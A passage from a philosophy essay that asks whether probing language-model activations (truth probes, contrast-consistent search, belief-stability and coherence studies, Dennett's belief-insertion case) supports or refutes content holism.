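3. Whatever a probe can read from a state alone belongs to that state alone, whatever else is the case.
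4. Therefore the state has its content independently of any others, and content holism is false.

Truth probes don't quite satisfy the premise about what probes do, because the researcher supplies the proposition. Feng and colleagues' probes come closer, because they output a proposition. One may also doubt that a probe reads a state "alone" when researchers have fitted it to hundreds of other activations. Even if it does, the argument still depends on the step from what a probe can read in a state to what belongs to the state. I will call this step the readability premise.

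### A banknote

The readability premise is false of banknotes. A shopkeeper can tell that a note is worth twenty euros just by looking at it, and a ticket machine also examines only the note. Yet the note is worth twenty euros only because a central bank issued it and people accept it in exchange for goods. If everyone forgot overnight that money had ever existed, the note would still have "20" printed on it and the machine would still accept it, but the note would be worthless.

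The shopkeeper's reading is reliable because the institutions stay in place while she reads. Similarly, researchers who fit a probe to a trained model usually test it on the same model with the same weights, so everything else the model has learned stays in place. The probe would therefore work equally well whether or not the state's content depended on the rest, so its success is not evidence either way.

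One might reply that a located state, unlike a printed number, causes the model's answers by itself. When Marks and Tegmark shifted a single activation, the model's labels changed. A state's effects here and now seem to depend on what it is like here and now. So if the state causes the answer because of its content, it seems the content must be in the state.

Lewis (1994) makes a point in *Reduction of Mind* that counts against this reply. Economists use poverty and debt to explain things, although neither is a feature of a person considered alone, since whether Fred is in debt depends on his creditors. But it is not unscientific to say that Fred stays poor because of his debts. Likewise, the shopkeeper hands over the goods because the note is worth twenty euros, although she reacts only to what she can see of it. So we can explain a state's effects by its content, even if it has this content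 only because of its relations to other states.

### Beliefs as a map

Lewis's essay also casts doubt on the assumption that there is a separate state for the probe to read. He starts from a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey (not the Ramsey of Network A), who compared our beliefs to a map by which we steer. On a map of Melbourne, Collingwood lies east of Fitzroy, but no part of the map represents only this. Any piece that shows both suburbs also shows something of their size and shape. If we keep trimming the piece, there is no definite point at which it becomes too small to represent anything. In a list of sentences, by contrast, each sentence is a smallest part that is true or false.

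Lewis concludes that if our beliefs are like a map, then "beliefs" is "a bogus plural". On that view, we have beliefs the way we have the blues or the mumps, where the word is plural but doesn't refer to several separate things.

Even so, a reader can answer questions about a map one at a time. A very simple map might record only how far east four suburbs lie, with invented distances: Carlton 1, Fitzroy 2, Collingwood 3 and Richmond 4. A linear probe for "Richmond is east of Carlton" multiplies Richmond's number by 1, Carlton's by −1 and the others by 0. The score is 4 − 1 = 3, which is positive, so the probe classifies the proposition as true. Six such probes, one for each pair of suburbs, can each read off one proposition without error. But the map contains only four numbers, and each contributes to three of the propositions.

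Some of these six propositions cannot be changed alone. To make it false on the map that Richmond is east of Carlton, someone has to move one or both of them. Because Fitzroy and Collingwood were between them, the move also makes at least two of the other five propositions false. A researcher who looked only at the six successful probes might think she had located six separate beliefs, and would discover her mistake when she tried to change the one about Richmond and Carlton.

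Language models seem to contain something like this map. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes work by Gurnee and Tegmark, who fitted linear probes to the activations of Llama-2 models. The probes recovered where places lie and when events happened, although the models had learned from text alone. The plotted locations closely matched real geography. Such a model may have no separate state for the proposition that Paris is north of Rome, even though anyone with the probes could work it out from the activations for the two cities.

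Researchers have found a similar structure for probabilities. They trained networks on sequences from a source whose output depends on a hidden state, which the networks have to guess. Levinson (2026) reports in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* that such networks represent their guess as a position in a geometric figure whose corners stand for the possible states. With three states, the figure is a triangle. A point at a corner represents certainty, and the point in the centre gives each state a probability of one third. Moving the point always changes at least two of the probabilities, because they have to add up to 1. Levinson asks whether models trained on ordinary text develop similar figures.

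Lewis thinks that everyday psychology leaves open whether our beliefs are map-like and that science might settle it. He compares the case to the shivers. Normally there is no such thing as one shiver. But if each firing of a certain neuron set off four seconds of shivering, and a long bout consisted of overlapping episodes, it would be reasonable to call each episode one shiver. Similarly, researchers could show that a model has separate beliefs by changing one and leaving the rest as they were.

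Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, doubt that thought could be map-like. Someone who understands the sentence "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles" presumably has a thought with just that content, but any piece of a map that shows this also shows other things about the two cities. It is also hard to see how a map could represent that this sugar would dissolve if you put it in your coffee, or that Sam believes Cathy said something. Blumson, in *Mental Maps*, thinks the contrast between maps and language is mistaken, because both have parts that combine to make wholes. The first two points are good reasons to doubt that all beliefs form a map. But if even some of a model's information is map-like, a successful probe need not have found a separate state for the proposition it targets.

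Finding separate belief states would not settle the question about content for Lewis anyway. Margolis and Laurence quote his summary, on which content belongs primarily to the whole system of beliefs and desires, which may or may not divide into smaller pieces that also have contents. If probes found such pieces, they would show how the system divides, but Lewis would still think the pieces get their contents from the whole system.

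### Contents fixed by covariation

Someone who wants to refute holism can argue from a theory of content instead of the readability premise. Covariation theories, which develop the simple realist view of Sydney's state about beer, hold that a state's content depends on what it reliably varies with in the world. This fits well with probing, since a probe can succeed only if the activation varies with the property researchers are testing for. Goldstein and Levinstein argue on such grounds that language models represent the world.

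In Fred Dretske's version, a state carries the information that p if, given the state and certain background conditions, the probability of p is 1. Smoke, for example, carries the information that there is fire. Dretske holds that a state represents that p if it carried this information at the end of the period in which the subject learned to use it. The subject can then be mistaken, because the state may later occur when p is false. If a state had to carry the information at every moment to represent that p, nobody could represent something false.

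No probe is right all the time, but other theorists ask for less than a probability of 1. One option is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces our uncertainty about another, which Yetman (2025) uses in *Representation in large language models*. If half the sentences in a set are true, our uncertainty about whether a given one is true is that of a coin toss, or one bit. Suppose a probe's verdict is right 95 per cent of the time, for true and false sentences alike. The uncertainty that remains once we know the verdict is

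−0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.29 bits,

so the verdict provides about 0.71 bits. A probe that only guesses provides none.

Othello-GPT is probably the best example for the covariation theorist. Li and colleagues, whose work Goldstein and Levinstein use as a case study, trained a network on lists of Othello moves, without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Probes nevertheless recovered whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. A sufficiently powerful probe might have learned the rules itself and worked out the board from a record of the moves. To rule this out, the researchers altered the activations to represent a different board, and the network's predicted moves changed to match.

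Othello-GPT comes closer than any language model to a counterexample to moderate holism. A person who believes that there is a black disc on a square also believes that discs are objects and that somebody put this one there, but the network has no such beliefs. In Othello, however, a player may place a disc only where it traps a line of the opponent's discs between that disc and another of their own, so the state for one square can affect the predicted moves only in combination with the states for other squares. If a state's content depends on what the state does, it also depends on those other states. A covariation theorist will answer that content depends instead on what causes the state.

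Fodor's version of the theory conflicts most with holism. Margolis and Laurence explain that on such a theory a representation expresses a property if a law connects the two, and that the thinker's cognitive mechanisms usually sustain this law without being part of the content. For example, protons cause a physicist's thoughts about protons only through instruments and the theories she uses to read them. But a physicist with different instruments and a rival theory could also think about protons, provided her thoughts responded reliably to protons. So no particular belief makes the physicist's thought a thought about protons. In principle, a creature with no other beliefs could have that thought, if something else connected the creature to protons.

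If this theory is true, content holism is false, whatever probes have found. But the theory is harder to apply to whole propositions than to things like protons. Paris was in France throughout the model's training, so no state could covary with whether it was. On Dretske's definition, every state carries the information that Paris is in France, because the probability of this is 1 whatever state the network is in. A truth direction does covary with truth across thousands of sentences, but not with any one fact. A covariation theorist can answer that the belief gets its content from one state for Paris and another for France. This would make the belief depend on other contentful states, but not on other beliefs.

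Chalmers distinguishes theories that base a state's content on its causes from theories that base it on its effects. Probing by itself relies on facts about causes, while interventions rely on facts about effects. He says causes seem to settle content well for perception, but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Effects work better for those concepts, but often leave several contents possible. Many theorists therefore appeal to both. Other attitudes then matter again, because what Sydney does about the beer depends on what else she believes and wants.

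Fodor himself requires more than covariation. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, he thinks a genuine mental representation must affect behaviour in ways that match ordinary reasoning. But the realist can answer here, as in the case of Sydney and the neurologist, that such a condition may settle whether a state is a belief without giving it its content. Margolis and Laurence also give this answer to Lewis.

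### Copying an activation into an empty network

A thought experiment shows how little the covariation theory has in common with the readability premise. Suppose we copy the activation that a trained model computes at the full stop of "Paris is in France" into the same place in a second network, then let the second network's computation continue. The second network has the same architecture, but its weights are random, so it has learned nothing.

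The original probe still outputs "true" with the same score when applied to the second network, because the score depends only on the activation and the probe's coefficients. But the later layers turn the activation into meaningless predictions. The network won't continue with a remark about the Seine, and it won't label "Paris is in Spain" as false. Hardly anyone would say that it believes that Paris is in France.

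The same thing can happen on a much smaller scale. Network A's pattern for "Dogs have fur", divided by 100 for convenience, is (0.21, 0.75, 0.73, 0.12). The weights and biases below are invented.

| | Weights to the output unit | Bias | Total | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network | −2, 3, 3, −2 | −1 | 2.78 | 0.94 (true) |
| Second network | 3, −3, −2, 1 | 0.5 | −2.46 | 0.08 (false) |

The same pattern occurs in both networks, but it marks a sentence as true in one and false in the other. So the pattern doesn't stand for anything apart from the weights that receive it. This doesn't establish holism, because holists claim that content depends on other contentful states, and weights need not be such states.

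Yetman's account explains what the random network lacks. On this account, a state represents something if it carries information about that thing which the system can exploit, the information enables the system to behave reliably with regard to the thing, and the state helps to cause the behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the city's streets, but somebody who could use it only to soak up spilled milk couldn't exploit that information. Similarly, we can learn something from the copied activation because we know where it came from, but the random network can't exploit that information.

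A covariation theorist should agree that the copied activation has no content in its new surroundings. It occurs there only when a researcher copies it in, so it doesn't covary with anything to do with Paris. On this theory too, a state's content depends on things outside the state, so the theorist must reject the readability premise.

The opponent of holism can improve the experiment by copying more of the original model. Suppose the second network also receives all the earlier layers, and only the later ones are random. The activation now occurs whenever the input is "Paris is in France", and similar activations occur for paraphrases. On Fodor's theory, the activation has its original content again. Margolis and Laurence note that his theory also assigns content to the states of a creature like Davidson's lightning-made double, because they stand in the same lawful relations as the original's.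 Dretske's theory might not assign the activation that content, since the second network never went through a learning period.

But this network has learned other things too. To respond alike to different ways of saying that Paris is in France, and differently to "Paris is in Spain", the copied layers have to distinguish Paris from Rome, France from Spain, and being in a country from being near it. A device without these abilities could light a lamp on receiving exactly the letters "Paris is in France", but the lamp would covary with those letters and have nothing to do with the city. Holists will say that the activation's content depends on other contentful states in the copied layers. Fodor would say that the layers are a mechanism that connects the activation to its subject, as instruments connect a physicist to protons, and the probe's reading is the same on both views.

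Even with the covariation restored, the network could not use the activation for anything. Fodor is the best-known defender of the view that beliefs are sentences in an inner language, which the brain stores much as a computer stores text, so that each belief has its own vehicle. But in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's illustration of this view, a robot that has stored a sentence about the composition of water counts as believing it because the robot manipulates that sentence together with "other relevant sentences" to produce suitable answers. A stored sentence that never interacted with any others would not meet this condition.

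Researchers could learn more by working in the opposite direction, trying to remove nearly everything a model has learned about France, Paris and cities except the state that the probe reads for "Paris is in France". The fair test would be whether the model still drew conclusions that need few further premises, such as that something is in France, or that anyone who says Paris is not in France is wrong. If it drew these conclusions and acted on them, moderate holists would have a serious counterexample. If the probe still output "true" but the model could only repeat the sentence, the model would be like Mrs T in her last weeks.

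## Whether reading a probe already relies on holism

A holist can do more than point out that probes leave her view standing. She can argue that a researcher who reads a belief off an activation has already relied on holism, as Davidson's interpreter does, so the reading can't count against it. The argument might go like this:

1. Whatever sentences a researcher uses to train a probe, many properties besides truth separate them in the same way.
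2. So the probe's success on these sentences doesn't settle whether its direction stands for what the model takes to be true or for one of the other properties.
3. What settles it is how the verdicts on different sentences are related. A sentence and its negation should get opposite verdicts, and paraphrases the same one. A conjunction should come out true only if both its parts do. If the model accepts one sentence, it should be readier to accept others that follow from it.
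4. Therefore a researcher can attribute a single belief to a model only as part of a pattern of attributions.

The first premise has good support, since probes that accurately sorted affirmative sentences failed on sentences containing "not". Researchers have also tested the premise about what settles the matter by trying to find truth using only the relations between verdicts.

### Finding truth without labels

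Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, fitted probes without labels marking which sentences were true, because the people who usually supply those labels make mistakes or can't check an answer. Their method, contrast-consistent search, instead relies on logical rules that truth obeys and that they expected few other features of a text to obey.

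They begin with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and write each one out twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". Call the two texts x+ and x−. The most obvious difference between the two groups of texts is the last word, so the researchers subtract from each activation the average for its group. A linear probe then gives each text a score, and a standard formula turns the score into a number p between 0 and 1, which they treat as the probability that the text is true. A program adjusts the probe's coefficients to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible on average:

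(p(x+) − (1 − p(x−)))² + min(p(x+), p(x−))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to about 1, as they should if exactly one of the answers is right. The second term is small when at least one of the probabilities is near 0, so it penalises a probe that gives both answers a probability near 0.5.

Suppose the probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2. The loss is then (0.9 − 0.8)² + 0.2² = 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Other pairs of values show what each part contributes:

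| p(x+) | p(x−) | Consistency part | Confidence part | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without the confidence part, a probe could get a perfect loss by outputting 0.5 for every input, and without the consistency part, it could do so by always outputting 0.

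On ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2 per cent of the time, averaged across five models. Asking the models directly gave 67.2 per cent, and probes trained with labels reached 83.7. (Burns and colleagues also tested a sixth model but left it out of these averages because its training had included nine of the ten sets.) When the researchers tried to mislead one model by putting wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of its own answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8.

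The first two rows of the table have the same loss but give opposite answers. Negation treats true and false alike, so the probe can sort the answers into two groups without showing which group is true. Burns and colleagues scored both labellings against the right answers and kept the better one, but they point out that conjunctions could in principle settle the question without labels. Joining a statement from one group to a statement from the other with "and" always gives a false statement, so the group the joined statements fall into must be the false one.

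This works only if "and" means *and* to the model. If we swap true and false throughout, "and" behaves as "or" did before, because joining a true statement and a false one with "or" gives a true statement. The same two groups therefore fit two interpretations. On the first, the model uses "and" as we do. On the second, it accepts everything we thought it rejected and uses "and" to mean *or*. Nobody would seriously propose the second for a model trained on English, but that is because we already have a view about what the model's words mean. The researcher is therefore in the same circle as Davidson's interpreter, who needs to know what speakers mean to work out what they believe, and vice versa.

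### Bananas, sheds and Alice

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that a probe can get the same loss by dividing the questions in two in any way as by dividing them according to truth. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question contains an even number of letters, and the reverse when it contains an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0. Even ten questions can be answered in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all with a loss of 0.

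The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that the method will find them. A linear probe may be unable to compute most of these divisions, and truth might be the easiest one to find. Farquhar and colleagues tested this by giving a 70-billion-parameter model film reviews and using probes to classify them as positive or negative. The probes worked well with ordinary prompts, but when the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance level, 50 per cent. In a substantial number of runs, contrast-consistent search produced a probe that detected perfectly which word had been added.

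Real texts don't end in "Banana", so they also tried a more natural prompt. It introduced Alice, an expert whose opinions on reviews everybody copies, and included either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", again at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion and did badly at predicting whether the reviews themselves were positive or negative.

These results are a problem for both the holist's argument and the method. Farquhar and colleagues found that contrast-consistent search makes much the same predictions as a standard technique that finds the direction along which the activations vary most and ignores consistency. So the probes were mostly picking out whichever feature was most prominent. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) attributes the problem to the same cause. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent feature,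 the difference between "Yes" and "No", but the next most prominent one need not be knowledge.

The relation between a sentence and its negation is therefore far from enough to pick out truth, because verdicts that respect it can be consistent without showing whose view they express. It couldn't have ruled out Alice's opinions, which respect negation too. If she thinks a review is positive, she doesn't think it is negative.

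### Coherence and uniformity

A defender of the argument can say that the method used only one logical relation, and that using more would work better. Herrmann and Levinstein require more, setting four conditions for calling a state in a language model belief-like: accuracy, use, coherence and uniformity. Accuracy is judged on questions that the model should get right, and they connect this condition with the principle of charity. Use means that the model relies on the state to produce its output.

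Coherence requires the verdicts to be logically consistent, or nearly so, and to obey the laws of probability if they come in degrees. Rephrasing a sentence must not change its verdict, so "the cup is to the right of the dog" must get the same verdict as "the dog is to the left of the cup". A method that gives verdicts on "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" must also give one on the two joined by "and". A researcher can test all this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model that is confident the number is even should not be equally confident that it is odd.

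Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge a debt to Davidson and Lewis, who treat coherence as a precondition for attributing any beliefs, and say that their own coherence condition plays a similar role. Without some coherence across rephrasings and combinations, we couldn't make sense of a model as representing truth, and would see only superficial patterns in its states. If a model accepted "Seven is larger than two" and rejected "Two is smaller than or equal to seven", we wouldn't know what it believed.

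They also warn that coherence alone is too weak, because other features satisfy it too. Their examples include "most Westerners believe this" and "this is true at world w", where w is a possible way for things to be. A coherence test that includes conjunctions could expose the first of these, but not the second. Suppose that one of three people thinks both coffee and wine are healthy, another thinks so only of coffee, and the third only of wine. Two of them accept "Coffee is healthy" and two accept "Wine is healthy", but only one accepts "Coffee and wine are healthy". So a direction that stood for majority opinion would sometimes classify two sentences as true and their conjunction as false.

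No logical test could rule out the other feature. Let w be a possible world exactly like ours except that Paris is in Spain, with whatever other differences that requires. At w, exactly one of a sentence and its negation is true, and a conjunction is true if and only if both parts are. A direction that stood for truth at w would therefore pass every test of coherence that truth itself passes. The researcher can reject it only because it classifies "Paris is in Spain" as true and she assumes that the model is right about Paris. Davidson faced the same problem with human speakers, which is why his principle of charity requires correspondence with the facts as well as coherence. The premise about what settles the matter should mention both. The researcher still relies on a pattern, since she has to assume that the model is right about many things at once.

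Uniformity requires one way of decoding the activations to work for every subject, from the locations of cities to the sizes of numbers. This condition doesn't come from Davidson. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that it goes against the spirit of theories on which belief requires no inner representation, and they defend it partly on practical grounds. If one method can decode beliefs about every subject, researchers can use it to find out what a model thinks on questions where nobody knows the answer. An interpretivist wouldn't care if Sydney's brain stored her beliefs about drinks in one way and her beliefs about numbers in another. He might add that a direction could work for every subject and still represent the wrong thing, as one that tracked truth at w would.

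### How premises move a probe's score

All these tests compare verdicts on sentences one at a time. Holists also expect beliefs to affect one another, as when Clouseau's other beliefs lead him to conclude that the butler is lying. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) looked for such effects by putting other sentences before the one they were testing.

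Some of the researchers' material comes from school science. One question asks whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is a winter month there. The sentence being tested says that one of the two answers is correct, and the premises support it if that answer is December and contradict it if it is June. In other versions, the researchers reversed the premises by calling them incorrect, or replaced them with unrelated sentences or random characters.

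The table shows the average scores, between 0 and 1, from a logistic-regression probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The researchers trained the probe on answers without premises before them.

| Premises before the answer | Answer that the premises support | Answer that they contradict |
|---|---|---|
| Called correct | 0.78 | 0.24 |
| Called incorrect | 0.59 | 0.41 |

With no premises, the average score for all answers was 0.50. So the probe's score for an answer changes a lot when the text contains reasons for or against it, although the probe's training data contained no such reasons. When the researchers trained a probe on answers preceded by premises, the scores in the top row became 0.92 and 0.10.

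Calling a supporting premise incorrect mostly cancels its effect, but not completely. Schouten and colleagues distinguish two ways a model might treat such a premise. If it follows what the text says, adding the premise should leave the score unchanged or lower it. If it relies on its own assessment of the premise instead, the score should be as high as it was before the premise was called incorrect. The figure of 0.59 lies between these two predictions. In another model, instruction tuning made the later layers more responsive to what the text asserted.

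The probe also responded to things that had no bearing on the answer. For the probe in the table, an unrelated premise moved the score about 0.9 times as far as a relevant one on average, and random characters moved it about as far. These shifts can go either way, so they mostly cancel out when the scores themselves are averaged. The figures were lower for the probe trained with premises, but still above a half. This suggests that the direction picks up a good deal besides the model's view of the answer. An extreme holist might welcome the result, since she thinks that everything a person believes bears on everything else, but her view doesn't explain the effect of random characters, which aren't beliefs.

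The most useful result for the holist came from an experiment that kept the text fixed. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of the premises backwards along the probe's direction, as if the model had come to doubt them, and then applied the probe to the answer. Scores fell by at most about ten percentage points for supported answers and rose for contradicted ones. The state for one sentence therefore partly depends on where the states for other sentences lie along the same direction. Contrast-consistent search only compared a probe's outputs, but here changing one state of the model changes another, in roughly the way that losing a reason should change a belief.

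### Coherence among credences

Philosophers use "credence" for how firmly someone holds a belief. If attributing beliefs depends on a pattern, it matters how well a model's credences fit together. Three recent studies measure this, two from a model's outputs and one from its activations.

Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, used the probabilities that models assign to words. In their example, somebody names a favourite author, either Jane Austen or William Shakespeare, and also says "I prefer reading social observers." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model assigns the two names equal probability at the start, and assigns the remark four times as much probability from someone who has named Austen as from someone who has named Shakespeare. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence,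 Austen should then be four times as likely as Shakespeare. If the model makes her only twice as likely, its update is in the right direction but half the correct size on the logarithmic scale that the researchers use.

They did this for 6,460 combinations of items such as authors and remarks, and calculated the correlation between the changes the models should have made and those they did make. In the Llama 3 family, the correlation rose from 0.66 for a model with 1.2 billion parameters to 0.74 for one with 8 billion, and bigger models also did better in the other families, with one exception. But the changes were too small throughout, which even a perfect correlation would not rule out. Those in the two Llama models were 0.38 and 0.46 times as large as the models' own probabilities required. Imran and colleagues also doubt whether the probability of some words is a good guide to a belief.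 The probability that a text will name Austen seems to concern what some writer is likely to say, and a model could assign it without having any view about anyone's favourite author.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked models directly for the probabilities of future events. They looked for Dutch books, which are sets of bets that someone would accept based on their own credences but that are certain to lose them money. Suppose exactly one of two events will happen, and someone gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.5. That person should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket that returns a dollar if the first event happens, and 50 cents for a similar ticket on the second. Together the tickets cost $1.10 and are sure to return exactly a dollar.

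When Filbry and colleagues asked related questions in separate chats, more than half of the scenarios allowed a Dutch book for almost every model and every rule of probability that they tested. When they asked the same questions in one chat, this happened in three of 30 scenarios for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and in one scenario for its Gemma 4 31B. They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting common representation behind their separate answers. If so, the coherence within one chat may show that a model can make its next answer fit its earlier ones. We wouldn't be convinced that a person had settled opinions if she contradicted herself whenever she couldn't see her earlier answers.

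Only the remaining study, *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), reads activations. It begins with a case in which a model is equally confident that Paris is in France and that Oslo is in Norway, but also finds it plausible that Oslo is in Sweden. The model's belief about Oslo then seems more fragile than its belief about Paris.

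To measure this, they train a probe that can answer "true", "false" or "neither", and count a statement as one of the model's beliefs if the probe answers "true". For each belief P, they then apply a probe to sentences of the form "Given x, P", where x is any other statement that wasn't classified as "false". The stability of P is the proportion of these statements for which P's probability stays above a threshold. If there are 200 of them, and the probability of the belief about Oslo stays above the threshold for 150, the belief's stability is 0.75.

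In 12 models, beliefs about the locations of cities had a typical stability of 0.88, compared with 0.71 for beliefs about what drugs treat and 0.74 for beliefs about the meanings of words. A model's confidence in a statement accounted for less than half of the variation in the statement's stability. Dies and colleagues also asked whether the probabilities of P, x, and P given x could belong to one coherent system. At most 0.21 per cent of the pairs passed exactly, but most came close. Making the probabilities coherent would have required changing each by about 1.5 percentage points for cities and 6.2 for word meanings.

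They then matched beliefs that a model held with similar confidence but different stability, and had a user challenge the model about each one three times. In 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, the less stable beliefs moved more on average. The effect is small and uncertain, since the confidence interval lay wholly above zero in only 11 of the 36. Dies and colleagues caution that the probe's probabilities are estimates, not direct observations of a credence. Their training labels for the conditionals probe also came from a logical theory of conditionals, so some of the coherence may come from the probe's training rather than the model.

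### Evidence for content and what constitutes it

Even if the argument is right that nobody can tell what a state in a model stands for without looking at its relations to many others, a realist about mental representation can still reject holism. As in the comparison of belief with measles, negations, paraphrases and premises may be symptoms by which a researcher recognises a state's content, without being part of what gives it that content. The argument concerns what a researcher can attribute, and it leads to content holism only if nothing beyond correct attribution fixes content. Interpretivists assume this, but experiments with probes don't make the assumption any more plausible to someone who rejects it.

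The interpretivist can answer that the evidence fits more than one account of what the probe's direction represents. Many people believe that red makes bulls angry, although the movement of the matador's cape provokes them. Suppose a probe classifies "Red makes bulls angry" as true. Its direction might represent what people commonly believe, or it might represent what the model takes to be true, in which case the model shares the mistake. Testing more misconceptions won't help, because the same two explanations will apply to each. The researcher has to find out what else the model accepts, for example whether it expects a bull to ignore a blue cape, or treats the claim about red as something that people say.

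For the interpretivist, these further connections make it a mistake by the model rather than a correct record of popular opinion. A simple covariation theory can't draw this distinction. If a model shares most popular misconceptions, its state varies more closely with popular opinion than with the truth. On that theory, the state therefore represents popular opinion, and every widely shared error counts as an accurate representation of it. Doctors don't have this problem with measles because they can test for the virus.

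This is a serious challenge to the realist, but it doesn't defeat her. She can say that "Red makes bulls angry" gets its content from the model's states for red, bulls and anger, whichever of the two explanations is correct. The further connections decide only whether the model accepts that content or merely records that others do. She then concedes that accepting a proposition depends on a pattern, but not that its content does. To challenge this reply, the interpretivist would have to show that the states for red and for bulls also depend on other contents. The paraphrase test is relevant here, because our reason for saying that an activation represents the cup as being to the right of the dog, and not the reverse, is that the model treats it like "the dog is to the left of the cup". But the realist can say that this too is only evidence of the activation's content and doesn't determine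 it.

So researchers rely on holism about attribution when they interpret their probes. This reliance undermines the idea that a probe reads a state's content from that state alone, because the researcher consulted many other states before she knew what the probe was reading. But it doesn't show that the probes' success supports Davidson, since a realist would expect the same procedure to work.

Something can also be coherent without having beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, note that a dictionary carries information about the world but doesn't know anything. Yet the entries in a good dictionary agree with one another better than most people's beliefs do. Hofweber and colleagues distinguish being irrational, which is failing to meet the norms of rationality, from being arational, which is not being subject to them. A dictionary is arational,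 so if two of its entries conflict, the editors have made a mistake but the dictionary isn't irrational.

Davidson also requires a belief to count against its opposite, and measuring how often a model's credences agree can't by itself show that they meet this requirement. The experiment with shifted premises comes closer to showing it, because the researchers created a conflict and the model's state for the answer changed accordingly. Hofweber and colleagues think coherence norms apply to only some language models, depending partly on whether their training rewarded truthfulness.

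### Logical neighbours and the wider web

The relations in these tests are also narrower than those Davidson had in mind. In his example, a woman who wonders whether a gun is loaded needs beliefs about guns and about the object in the drawer, as well as logical ones. A system could reject "The gun is not loaded" whenever it accepted "The gun is loaded", and get every conjunction right, without representing anything about bullets. It could do the same with nonsense words, since the probabilities that the blicket is dorfed and that it isn't should add up to 1 whatever a "blicket" is.

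Mrs T could probably have passed such a test in her last weeks. Her reasoning still seemed sharp, so if someone had asked her whether McKinley was assassinated, and then whether he was not, she might well have said yes and then no. Checking her answers against the rules for "not" and "and" could not have revealed that she had lost the connections between assassination and death.

Paraphrases require more, though how much depends on the paraphrase. Reordering "Paris is in France and Proust was French" requires only a grasp of "and". Seeing that "Somebody murdered McKinley" follows from "McKinley was assassinated" requires knowing what an assassination is. Premises from a school science question require still more, since inferring the date of New York's shortest day from its position in the northern hemisphere takes knowledge about seasons and daylight that no logical rule contains. Of all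 the experiments, the one by Schouten and colleagues therefore comes closest to testing the kind of web that Davidson described, but the test is rough, because unrelated sentences moved its scores nearly as much as relevant ones did.

High graded stability is ambiguous evidence that a belief belongs to the same web. A belief can stay above the threshold because many others support it, or because nothing else affects it. A state that ignored every other statement would have a stability of 1, and so would the only belief of a punctate mind, if someone could present it with other statements. The statements about cities mostly concern different cities, and learning that Surat is in India has no bearing on whether Oslo is in Norway. To tell a supported belief from an isolated one, a researcher would have to choose the conditions by their relevance, and check that the belief about Oslo stays above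 the threshold when she adds that Surat is in India and falls below it when she adds that Norway ceded Oslo to Sweden last year.

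## Whether a single belief can be inserted

A researcher can give a model a new belief and see what other beliefs come with it, instead of checking how other statements affect a belief the model already has. Dennett analyzed such a case long before anyone could try it.

### A brother in Cleveland

Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, discusses the idea that the brain stores beliefs as sentences in a code of its own. A "neurocryptographer" who could read this code should also be able to write in it. Suppose he rewires the brain of Tom, an only child, to add the sentence "I have an older brother living in Cleveland". Later, in a bar, a friend asks Tom whether he has any brothers or sisters. Tom mentions the brother in Cleveland, and the friend asks for his name. Tom might react in one of three ways:

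- He disowns the claim. He can't think why he said it, and remembers perfectly well that he has no brother.
- He invents supporting beliefs. The brother's name is Sam, and Tom has stories about their childhood.
- He repeats an isolated sentence. He doesn't know the name or anything else about the brother, and insists that he is an only child and has an older brother in Cleveland.

In the main text of the 1975 essay, Tom either disowns the claim or repeats it. A footnote adds a third outcome, in which Tom might unconsciously make up beliefs to protect the inserted one, as an oyster forms a pearl. Dennett credits Joan Straumanis with pointing to experimental evidence for this. All three outcomes appear in "Mechanism and Responsibility", another essay in his *Brainstorms* (1981), where a neurosurgeon has induced a large stock of beliefs about the brother and wiped out others.

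Dennett thinks the surgeon could wire a belief into Tom only by wiring in many others that fit with it. If Tom disowns the inserted claim, whatever the surgeon put in disappears as soon as Tom reflects on it. If he keeps repeating the claim, the surgeon has produced something like a tumour that makes him assent to a sentence. Dennett tells the story again in a later talk, *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, and says that holism has "got to be the case".

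But the story supports holism about believing better than it supports holism about content. Tom knows what a brother is and that Cleveland is a city, so the sentence he repeats still means that he has a brother there. Mrs T, by contrast, had lost the ideas of death and assassination. A realist about mental representation can therefore say that Tom has a state with the content that he has a brother in Cleveland but doesn't believe it. To test whether the content depends on other attitudes, the surgeon would have to operate on someone who had no concept of families or cities.

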